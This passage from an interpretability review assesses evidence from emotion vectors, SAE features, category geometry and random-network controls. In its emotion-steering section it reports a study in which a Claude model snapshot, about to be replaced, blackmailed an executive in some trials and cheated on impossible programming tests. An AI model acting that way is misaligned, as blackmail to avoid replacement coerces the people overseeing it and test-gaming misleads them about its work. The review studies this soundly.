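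Those two were almost perfect matches, with absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, but they pointed in the opposite direction. In each case the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions, and the SAE feature was active for only one of them. Forcing the SAE feature to a negative value, which it could never reach by itself, produced the other feature. In one case, this changed the intended output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

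Bal concludes that the SAE learned only one feature for each of these axes. But the SAE may have learned a second feature pointing the other way, which the matching rule passed over because its absolute cosine was slightly lower. Under Dorrell's theory, we would expect a second feature because the values lie on both sides of zero. Listing the best match with a positive cosine would settle the question. Either way, any claim that an SAE has found a feature must include the cosine's sign. The evidence comes from five pairs in two SAEs, each trained once.

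In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found that one feature was the closest match for eight of 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Some matched it with a positive sign and others with a negative sign. It would be strange to infer from this that any of these subjects is the opposite of another.

The reverse of an SAE feature also does not have to represent the opposite concept. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to describe an SAE feature in words after adding its direction to the model's activations. They then subtracted some of the directions instead.

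| Description of the feature | Description of its reverse |
|---|---|
| lessons learned | lesson plan |
| recent events | dates and years |
| more information | how to do something |

These are selected examples, and the model had learned to describe only ordinary features, so its descriptions of reversed ones may be unreliable. But the results look more like a change of subject within the same topic than a change to the opposite meaning. We would expect this if the SAE learned each direction from the inputs on which the feature is active, without information about what the opposite direction should mean.

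### Opposite emotions

Words with opposite meanings don't usually have opposite vectors. "Hot" and "cold" both occur near "water", "weather" and "drink", so static word embeddings tend to place them close together. In the two-dimensional example, the shared 3 could stand for temperature, with 1 for hot and −1 for cold. The cosine of 0.8 then reflects what the words have in common, and the cosine of −1 after centring reflects how they differ. But (3, 1) and (3, −1) could equally well be the vectors for "cat" and "dog", which aren't opposites, and the cosines would be the same.

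Emotion vectors offer a better test because there are many of them and psychologists have independently rated how emotions relate. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean of all 171 emotion vectors from each one, so the vectors add up to zero, and they still do after the neutral-text components are removed. Emotions of opposite valence (pleasantness), such as joy and sadness, had negative cosine similarities, while pairs such as fear and anxiety had high ones.

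By the formula above, the average cosine for 171 vectors is −0.006, so any strong opposition must come from how the emotions are arranged. The main axis, from fear and panic to joy and optimism, accounts for 26% of the variance. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones, which roughly corresponds to arousal, or intensity. If two emotions each had 26% of their squared length on the main axis, on opposite sides, and were otherwise unrelated, their cosine would be −0.26. The pattern of cosines was also stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. So there is good evidence that the vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions lie on opposite sides of the average emotion, although the average emotion is not the same as no emotion.

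The opposition also depends on whose emotion the vectors represent. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues to build one set of vectors for the speaker's emotions and another for the other person's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, although the pattern of cosines within each set was similar. The phrase "the joy direction" is therefore ambiguous even within one layer of one model.

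To see which words each vector makes more likely, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into next-token scores. Here are some of the tokens whose scores changed most.

| Vector | Tokens it favors | Tokens it disfavors |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | excited, excitement | silence, anger, angry |
| Sad | grief, tears, lonely | excited, excitement |
| Desperate | urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing, enjoying |
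| Nervous | nervous, anxiety | enjoyed, celebrating, proud |
| Surprised | shock, stun | dignity, tonight |

The reversed "happy" vector points toward angry words more than sad ones, and the reversed "sad" vector points toward excitement. The reversed "surprised" vector has no obvious meaning. This method ignores the layers between the vector and the output, but the results suggest that a negative cosine between joy and sadness reflects a general contrast between pleasant and unpleasant, and that neither vector is simply the other reversed.

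### Steering emotions in both directions

Sofroniew and colleagues also added and subtracted emotion vectors during a test in which an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials without steering. The table gives the blackmail rates when they added or subtracted a vector scaled to 5% of the typical length of an activation.

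| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

By this measure, the "calm" and "desperate" directions look like opposites. Steering with them also had opposite effects on how often the model cheated in programming tasks with impossible tests. As the steering strength went from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70% for "desperate" and fell from about 65% to 10% for "calm".

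The model's text differed, though. Subtracting "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, while adding "desperate" made the model cheat more without any visible sign of emotion. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, whereas adding "calm" reduced it. With "nervous" subtracted, the model also sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, even though the directions for emotions of opposite valence tend to have negative cosine similarity.

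Joy and sadness could still be opposites despite that last result. They could discourage blackmail for different reasons, just as a contented person and a despondent one might refrain from it for different reasons. Behaviors like blackmail depend on too many things to be a good measure of whether two emotions are opposites. The emotional tone of the text is a more direct measure.

To measure tone, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built concept vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, using neutral texts as the comparison (*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*). They then centred the vectors, found their principal components and fitted combinations of those components to the model's own valence and arousal ratings of the 27 emotion words.

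In Llama, the fitted axes correlated at 0.97 with the valence ratings and 0.87 with the arousal ratings. With only 27 emotions and several components to combine, high correlations are easy to get. Predicting human ratings of 44,728 other words is a better test, and there the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal.

They also steered the models' answers to neutral prompts along each axis. A separate model rated the valence and arousal of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with these changes at the highest strength:

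| Steering | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Towards unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Towards high arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| Towards low arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

Steering valence works almost equally well in both directions, as we would expect of an axis with two opposite ends. Arousal increased about three times as much as it decreased. The unsteered answers scored 3.29 for arousal, so there was room for a larger decrease, although the rating model may be less sensitive at the low end. Steering towards either end of the valence axis also made the text more intense, so reversing the direction doesn't reverse every effect, even for valence.

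Sun, Yan and colleagues also describe the emotions as forming a circle, as in a well-known diagram from psychology. They measure this by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, which gave 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76 for the three models. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would give 2√2, or about 2.83, so the lowest value, from the largest model, is no evidence of a ring. The evidence for a valence axis is much stronger than that for a circle.

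### Concepts and their antagonists

The largest collection of opposites comes from Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*. They chose 1,036 pairs of a concept and an "antagonist", such as hardiness and helplessness, and had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. Each concept story was matched with an antagonist story that began from the same setup, so the two share a topic, language and genre. The concept vector is the mean activation on the concept's stories minus the mean on the antagonist's.

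With this much data, the vectors are very stable. Two vectors for the same pair, built from separate halves of the stories, had a cosine of 0.994 or more. With only eight stories per side, the cosine between independently built vectors fell to 0.39–0.47, yet these vectors still ranked a new concept story above a new antagonist story 81–93% of the time. Concept vectors can therefore classify stories well even when the angles between them are unreliable.

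Scherbakov and colleagues used 1,035 of the pairs to steer three models in both directions. They had a language model give each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, relevance and fluency, and combined these with a harmonic mean. At the best setting for each model, the average combined score was between 1.18 and 1.27. This average covers both directions, so it could hide pairs that work in only one. For example, a pair that scored 2 for the concept and 0.5 for its antagonist would average 1.25.

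Another problem with interpreting the scores is that a high score may owe little to steering if the answer without steering would have scored about as high. In one example, a model was asked for a post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. Steering towards helplessness made the answer much gloomier, but steering towards hardiness barely changed it, because the original answer already praised hard work and determination.

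Even perfect scores in both directions wouldn't show that the model treats the two concepts as opposites. The vector points from the average antagonist story to the average concept story, so subtracting it moves the activations towards the antagonist. I expect a vector for pirates minus beekeepers would work the same way, with more pirates in one direction and more beekeepers in the other. Scherbakov and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a direction by a pair of concepts rather than a single one. They point out that contrasting the same concept with a different opposite can give a different vector. Their results are good evidence that models can use these contrasts, but the opposition was an input to the method.

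### A test for opposite meaning

To find out whether a model represents joy and sadness as opposites, researchers should build a vector for each emotion separately, against its own neutral baseline, with different topics and different neutral stories. The sadness stories would then not be used to build the joy vector.

The cosine between the joy and sadness vectors needs to be compared with the cosines of unrelated emotion pairs, not with zero. Subtracting a neutral mean raises all the cosines, even if the two vectors use different neutral stories, because both sets of stories estimate the same mean. If unrelated emotions have an average cosine of 0.5, a cosine of 0.1 for joy and sadness would be evidence of opposition, even though the two vectors don't point in opposite directions.

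A single opposed pair isn't enough to show that the opposition reflects meaning, because a model might store two features on one axis for other reasons. Researchers should choose a list of antonyms in advance and check whether their concept vectors are more opposed, as a group, than those of unrelated pairs that occur together about as often. Concept vectors don't involve an SAE, so an SAE's ban on negative activations can't affect the result. For a pair of SAE features, the equivalent check is to train another SAE that allows negative activations and see whether the two features merge into one.

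The last step is to add and subtract each vector separately, and to rate the resulting text for every emotion on the list.

| Source of the opposition | Cosine between separately built vectors | Effect of subtracting the joy vector |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's subtraction | About the same as for unrelated pairs | Less joy, with no particular increase in sadness |
| Unrelated features on one axis | Very low for some pairs, whether or not they are antonyms | More of whatever shares the axis |
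| Opposite meaning | Lower for antonyms than for unrelated pairs | More sadness |

The token scores from Claude suggest that subtracting joy might produce anger. If it does, the opposition is between pleasant and unpleasant emotions in general. Subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much sadness comes from disturbing the model at all.

Scherbakov and colleagues have already released most of the material for this test, the stories they generated for about $500. Writing a third, neutral story for each setup would probably cost about $250 more and would let researchers build a separate vector for each side of all 1,036 pairs.

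## Category shapes tested against random words and untrained weights

Besides opposition, researchers use the angles between vectors to look for the relation between a category and its subcategories, such as animals and mammals. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, claimed that a category's vector is perpendicular to the difference between it and any subcategory's vector, and that the vectors of sibling categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent). They tested this on two models from 2024, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, then ran the same code on meaningless categories and on random weights, and found similar shapes.

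### Whitening and the causal inner product

The claim is about the last step of a language model. The model turns a text x into a vector λ(x), and every token y has an output vector γ(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). As with queries and keys in attention, a matching change of coordinates for λ(x) and γ(y) can alter the angles between output vectors without affecting any prediction. Researchers therefore have to choose the coordinates in which to measure these angles.

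Park and colleagues want coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. They call the dot product in such coordinates the causal inner product, and estimate it by whitening the output vectors:

g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average output vector and C is the covariance matrix. The new vectors g(y) have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. When Park and colleagues only centred the vectors, the perpendicularity disappeared.

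Their definition of a category vector starts from what it should do. Adding the animal vector to λ(x) should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't change the odds of "dog" against "parrot", or it would also represent something about mammals or birds. This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the vector. With a suitable origin and length, an ideal category vector v satisfies

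v·g(y) = ‖v‖² for words in the category, and 0 for all other words.

Every mammal is an animal, so each mammal word's vector has a dot product of ‖v_animal‖² with the animal vector. If the mammal vector is an average of these word vectors, it has the same dot product, so v_animal·(v_mammal − v_animal) = 0. The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a step perpendicular to it, so it is longer than the animal vector and not perpendicular to it.

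Park and colleagues prove that the vectors for sibling categories form a simplex if the model can give the siblings any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for mammals, birds and fish lay on one line, moving along that line could not make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammals against birds.

To test these predictions, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by which is a kind of which. They collected the words under each concept, added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and kept the concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. For a category whose whitened vectors have mean m and covariance S, the estimated vector is

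v = (u·m)u, where u is S⁻¹m scaled to length 1.

This method, a variant of linear discriminant analysis, favors directions along which the category's words vary little. Most categories have fewer words than the space has dimensions, so Park and colleagues regularized S and used a pseudo-inverse. If the words vary equally in all directions, v is their mean. The cosines between category vectors and their differences from subcategory vectors were close to zero.

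### Nonsense categories and random weights

Golechha and colleagues had ChatGPT list words for six emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) and for five nonsense categories of about 100 words each. One nonsense category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots for both sets looked much like the plots for animals. The animal plots also looked much the same after the researchers replaced Gemma's output vectors with a random, untrained matrix.

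Their explanation begins with a vocabulary that has no more words than the space has dimensions. Whitening then makes all the word vectors perpendicular, whatever their angles were before. Suppose there are six tokens, a to f. We declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and d, e and f to be "rubes", and divide the bleggs into "lants" (a), "nants" (b) and "blips" (c). Golechha and colleagues define the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c, but then its dot product with lant − blegg is 1 − 3 = −2 for vectors of length 1. The example works if we use the average instead, as Park and colleagues' definition requires:

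- blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg·(lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube)·(lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

So invented categories have exactly the relations that Park and colleagues predict for real ones. (Centring makes the six vectors add up to zero, so their cosines are really −1/5, but all three relations still hold.)

Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, so whitening can't make all its word vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in n dimensions typically have cosines of about 1/√n, which is 0.022 here, so Golechha and colleagues expect arbitrary categories to satisfy the relations with an error of about that size. If the whitened vectors all have the same length, whitening also makes the mean squared cosine over all pairs of words, including each word paired with itself, exactly 1/n.

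Simplices are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Random vectors almost never do either in 2,048 dimensions. For the same reason, a further random vector nearly always lies outside the shape. The shape spanned by k vectors has at most k − 1 dimensions, so if k is no larger than n, the number of dimensions in the full space, the shape has no volume there, just as a triangle has no volume in a room. With more than n vectors the shape can have a volume, but according to Golechha and colleagues, a random vector would be likely to fall inside only if the number of categories had hundreds of digits. "Dog", "sandwich" and "running" would also form a triangle, so finding one is no evidence that the categories are among the model's concepts.

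A commenter on the critique doubted that either side's plots could have looked different. The mammal words helped determine both the mammal axis and the animal axis, so they were bound to score high on both. The commenter also thought that the plotting code made the second axis perpendicular to the first. The nonsense plots have the same problem, since each nonsense word helped determine the axes too.

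The emotion plot is weaker evidence than Golechha and colleagues suggest. They present it as showing that the sadness vector is perpendicular to its difference from the joy vector, the relationship expected between a category and its subcategory. Park replied that the plot didn't use a joy vector. Using their word lists, he found a cosine of 0.68 between the sadness vector and its difference from the joy vector, which is far from perpendicular. The cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. This similarity is plausible because a text that ends with "I feel" makes words for both emotions more likely.

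### Held-out words

In the same reply, Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a second version that added them. In the paper's most useful test for this purpose, Park and colleagues built each category vector from 70% of the category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. By the definition above, the ratio v·g(y)/‖v‖² should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. For most noun concepts, the ratio was near 1 for held-out members and near 0 for random words. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the ratio for held-out members fell to about 0.

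Nonsense categories should fail this test, because knowing some of their words doesn't help predict the others. Suppose a category vector is the mean of N word vectors of length 1, and the average cosine between two of these words is c. The squared length of the category vector is c + (1 − c)/N, and the average ratio for a new member is c divided by that squared length. With 100 words, the values are as follows:

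| Average cosine between words | Length of category vector | Ratio for held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Pairs of words can therefore look almost perpendicular even when the words share a strong common direction. This limits what can be concluded from the argument about errors of order 1/√n. The cosines in a random category are negative as often as positive, so they mostly cancel, but a consistent cosine of 0.02 adds up over 100 words.

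The length of the category vector also separates real categories from random ones when they have the same number of words. Someone repeated the simplex plots with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and got simplices again, but they were smaller than the one for animals. For categories of different sizes, the held-out ratio is easier to interpret because it is 0 for a random category of any size.

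However, shuffling the tokens also breaks the link between different forms of the same word. The lists can contain "dog", "dogs" and "Dog", and a random split often puts one form in the 70% and another in the 30%. If each word had four forms with a cosine of 0.5 to one another, and different words were unrelated, even a nonsense category would have a held-out ratio of about 0.5. The ratios near 1 are well above that, so the result would probably hold, but a fair control would keep all the forms of a word together.

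A second comparison uses sibling categories, such as mammals and birds. The cosines between category vectors followed the distances in WordNet, so siblings had similar vectors. After shuffling, a category's vector still resembled those of its subcategories, because they have words in common, but the vectors of siblings became nearly perpendicular. The similarity between siblings must therefore come from the model's vectors. This is decent evidence that the arrangement of the output vectors mirrors that of the categories.

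Park also defends the claim about simplices. He says that it contributes a vector with a definite length for each category, and that the theory predicts both a triangle and that each category's words will gather at its corner. In practice the words were somewhat spread out. Counting how many words land near the right corner could separate real categories from nonsense ones, but only if those words weren't used to build the vectors, and the published plots use vectors built from all the words.

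### How much the right angles add

Park and colleagues also tested perpendicularity with shuffled vectors. When they used all the words, the cosines stayed near zero even after shuffling. They attribute this, as in the blegg example, to the parent's word list containing the child's, which is enough to produce a right angle. They then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so the parent's sample no longer contained the child's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real categories but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. They call −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions and conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

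But −0.2 is about what the sampling should produce. Suppose a parent category has N words, all perpendicular and of length 1, and half of them belong to the child. The parent vector averages 0.7N words, so its squared length is 1/(0.7N), or about 1.43/N. Its dot product with the child vector comes only from words in both samples, and is 1/N on average. Therefore

v_parent·(v_child − v_parent) ≈ 1/N − 1.43/N = −0.43/N,

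which corresponds to a cosine of about −0.24. If the parent has three times as many words as the child, the cosine is about −0.19.

Real categories don't show this shift because their words share a large component, which makes the sampling error small by comparison. The test therefore confirms that category vectors generalize to new words, which the held-out ratios already showed, but it adds little evidence about right angles.

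For real categories too, some of the closeness to zero follows from arithmetic. If a category's subcategories cover it without overlapping, its mean is the average of their means, weighted by size. The weighted differences v_child − v_parent then add up to zero, and so do their dot products with v_parent. For example, if mammals' average dot product with the animal vector is above the average for all animals, the other animals' must be below it by enough to balance. This is true of any set of vectors, so only a narrow spread of cosines around zero could count as evidence. The argument is approximate here because Park and colleagues' estimator isn't exactly the mean and they left out small subcategories.

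Replacing the parent with a random category moved the cosine far from zero, which the paper presents as evidence that the right angles aren't just a product of high dimensions. But if the child vector v and the random parent vector r are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between v − r and r is −1/√2, or about −0.71, because r was subtracted. This comparison therefore mostly shows that the real parent and child are related, which their overlapping word lists guarantee.

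Park and colleagues also calculated what happens to the model's scores when they add the direction from one category to another.

| Direction added | Change between the two categories | Change between two subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 | −0.06 (mammal to reptile) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 | 0.38 (crystal to food) |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 | −0.15 (athlete to player) |

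In the first row, the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.1 on average, while the odds of reptiles against mammals barely changed. These changes are dot products with vectors built from the same words, so they largely restate the geometry, even though they look like the selective effect that the definition requires. For two random sets of 50 words with whitened vectors of typical length, the same calculation would give a change of about 9 between the sets and about 0 within either one. The calculation needs tests with shuffled words and held-out words as much as the plots do.

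### Other vectors and other concepts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, repeated the tests on Gemma 2B. With 70% samples, the cosines for real parents and children were again close to zero, and held-out members had larger projections than random words. Artificial vectors that they calculated from a formula for how often related words appear together showed the same pattern, with more variation. So the pattern separates real categories from shuffled ones, but it doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies in the model.

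They also ran a stricter control on small trees of 15 related words. They compared the main axes of the word vectors with the axes their theory predicts for such a tree, then shuffled the words within each tree, which keeps the topic and the vectors and changes only each word's place in the hierarchy. The unshuffled trees matched the prediction better. This is better evidence of a hierarchical arrangement than the right angles are, because related words in the wrong places would not pass this test. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama than in Gemma's output vectors.

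Park and colleagues say that their way of choosing coordinates works only for the final layer, and that how to measure angles in the inner layers is an open question. The method also requires every member of a concept to be a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, because his name takes more than one token.

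In November 2026, Gangloff reported that the right angles don't appear for mathematical concepts defined by texts. When he applied Park and colleagues' estimator to activations on texts about mathematical structures, the vector for a general structure was not perpendicular to the difference between it and the vector for a special case. The estimator's vectors also reflected which structures include which no better than his ordinary concept vectors did.

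This doesn't refute the results for output vectors, because the concepts, layers and way of collecting examples all differ. In WordNet, the word list for animals contains every word on the list for mammals, and this overlap pushes the cosine towards zero. Gangloff's data doesn't have this overlap, because the texts about a general structure are separate from the texts about its special cases.

A test on WordNet could remove the overlap too. Researchers could build the animal vector from birds, fish and reptiles only, then measure the projection of mammal words onto it. If the model has a direction for animals in general, the ratio should still be close to 1. A nonsense category would give 0. Having "dog" and "dogs" on the same list would no longer matter, because neither word would be used to build the vector.

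## Clusters of sparse autoencoder features

Park and colleagues took the categories for their tests from WordNet, but maps of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features seem to show categories that nobody chose in advance. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) maps the features of a one-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues drew similar maps for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Both teams noticed "neighborhoods" of related features. If they are real, these neighborhoods could show how a model groups its concepts, but the mapping method, the text or the SAE could also produce them.

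### How flat maps distort distances

Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Unrelated features in a high-dimensional space have cosines near 0, so they are all about 1.41 apart. At most three points on a flat page can be equally far apart, so a map of thousands of features has to put some unrelated ones close together and others far apart. Two features with a cosine of 0.3 are 1.18 apart, only 16% closer than an unrelated pair, but they may almost touch on the map.

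The usual methods, t-SNE and UMAP, don't try to preserve all the distances. They mostly try to keep each point close to its nearest neighbors. In t-SNE, the weight of point j as a neighbor of point i is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / (sum of exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²) over all k ≠ i),

where d is the distance in the full space. The method then moves the points around the page until weights computed from the map match these as well as possible. It chooses σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbors, a setting called the perplexity. If σ_i is 0.2, a feature 1.18 away gets about 1,800 times the weight of one 1.41 away, so a 16% difference in distance can decide which features end up side by side. The separate scales also make tight groups spread out and loose groups shrink, so the size of a group on the map is a poor guide to how similar its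 members are.

UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbors and gives the nearest one full weight, however far away it is. It pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. An isolated feature therefore tends to land next to another feature, and the gaps between groups depend partly on how strongly UMAP pushes points apart. Both methods can split a single random cloud of points into clumps when the number of neighbors is small. The maps are useful for finding possible groups, but testing whether a group exists requires the original vectors.

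### Co-firing "lobes" in Gemma-2-2b

Li and colleagues ran such a test, separately from their search for parallelograms. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with an average of 41 features active per token. They gave the model up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents in the Pile, a large text collection, and divided each document's tokens into blocks of 256. They counted two features as co-firing if both had a coefficient above 1 somewhere in the same block.

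They then grouped the features by spectral clustering, which treats them as a network with stronger links between features that co-fire more, and cuts the network where the links are weak. The clustering didn't use the features' directions. They called the groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

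To find out whether features in the same lobe also had similar directions, Li and colleagues used two measures:

- They clustered the features again, this time by cosine similarity, and calculated the adjusted mutual information between the two sets of clusters. This is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for chance agreement.
- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, using 80% of the features, and tested it on the other 20%.

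As baselines, they shuffled the labels of the cosine clusters and gave the classifier random directions. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations higher, respectively.

These numbers show that the relation is very unlikely to be an accident, but they don't show how strong it is. If a coin lands heads on 51% of 13.7 million tosses, the result is 74 standard deviations from what a fair coin would average, even though the bias is small. The two scores are a better guide to the relation's strength. The features also aren't independent evidence, because an SAE may split one concept into several features, which tend to have similar directions and fall in the same lobe.

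Comparison with the baselines shows that direction and co-firing are related, but the relation could still come from shared tokens, how often features are active, or how the SAE was trained.

Shared tokens are one possible explanation for the lobe. A feature for semicolons and one for curly brackets are both active in many blocks of code, and their directions may be similar because the model's input vectors for the two tokens are similar. In that case, the lobe would reflect which characters programmers type. Researchers could check this by repeating the test without features that are active mostly on one token. A stricter null model would keep Gemma's input vectors, randomize all its other weights and train a new SAE on the resulting activations. Any lobes in that SAE would come from the vocabulary and the architecture. Input vectors are probably not the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues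 found a closer relation between cosine similarity and co-firing at layer 12 than at layer 0.

Frequency can affect the co-firing measure. Two independent features that are each active in 1% of blocks agree in 98% of blocks, because both are nearly always absent, so a measure based on agreement makes them look closely related. Li and colleagues tried five measures, and the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, best matched the geometry. It is 0 for independent features at any frequency. But if a feature active in 1% of blocks appears only alongside one active in 50%, their phi coefficient is just 0.10, the highest possible value for those frequencies. Clusters based on phi may therefore still separate rare features from common ones, and the directions may also contain information about frequency, as word vectors do. Shuffling the labels only among features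 of similar frequency would control for this.

The SAE's design can also affect the angles between features that are active together. Suppose an activation is x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, and the SAE estimates f₁ by taking the dot product of x with d₁. The result is f₁ + f₂(d₁·d₂), which is correct only if the two directions are perpendicular. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) found that SAEs that use the same vector to detect and reconstruct a feature made features that were often active together nearly perpendicular. In SAEs that could use different vectors for the two steps, such pairs tended to have positive cosines instead. This effect concerns features active on the same token, whereas Li and colleagues counted any two active in the same block of 256 tokens, so it may matter less for their lobes. Training several kinds of SAE on the same activations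 would show how much it matters.

At a finer scale, similar directions are a poor guide to which features belong together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took three features each for colors, days of the week and temperature in Llama 3.1-8B. The cosines between the features' directions didn't separate the three groups, but two measures of how the features fire together did. One of these estimates the direct link between each pair after accounting for how often each feature is active and for the influence of the others. Nine features are a small sample, but the result makes sense, because a feature active for Monday and another active for Thursday can represent parts of the same concept without pointing in similar directions. A lobe for code is therefore much better supported than a small neighborhood labeled "days of the week" on a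 map of features.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Even a real cluster might consist of features that an SAE would find in any network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it, then use the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature.

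In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared. An SAE can therefore find easily described features in a network that has learned nothing, as long as the same token always has the same input vector.

One possible reason is that random networks preserve structure in their input. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, multiplying it by any matrix W gives f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂). This changes the directions but keeps the coefficients, so an SAE may still recover them. Heap and colleagues found signs of this in small examples that included nonlinear layers. They also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect explains their main result.

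The features of trained and random models did differ in a way that the scores did not measure. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while in random models they usually stayed specific to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still learn something from trained models that they can't learn from random ones.

Several SAE researchers and other readers discussed the paper in a LessWrong thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter blamed the scoring method, because "active on this token" is the easiest kind of description to get right, and pointed out that all the random features shown as examples in the paper were single-token features. Another noted that Anthropic had already tried random weights in 2023. In that experiment, Bricken and colleagues found many single-token features and others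 that were active on seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts, which they couldn't interpret. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

These replies explain why a random network can score well, but they also confirm that a good average score isn't evidence of learned concepts. The same problem applies to lobes, because single-token features for semicolons and curly brackets would fire together on code in a random network too. Only a test on such a network would show whether their directions would also be similar.

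### Partly random SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. Some features were active in 6% of samples and others in only about three in a million. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

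All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. With these frequencies, the top 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so the SAEs captured a much larger share of what matters for reconstruction than of the true features. Still, on a map with one dot for every SAE feature, most of the dots would not correspond to true features.

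When all the features were equally common, the same three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, so differences in frequency can't explain this failure. One of the three found only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. These results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. We can't use these percentages to estimate how many features an SAE recovers from a language model, because the artificial features were independent, unlike those of real text.

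The researchers then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the same layer that Li and colleagues studied, and compared them with versions in which the encoder (which detects features) or the decoder (which holds their directions) was partly or wholly random. These are the results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK:

| Version | Random part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
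| Fully trained | None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay within a cosine of 0.8 of random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder vectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the best single feature identifies a property such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and the fully trained ones scored 0.90, using a measure similar to Heap and colleagues'.

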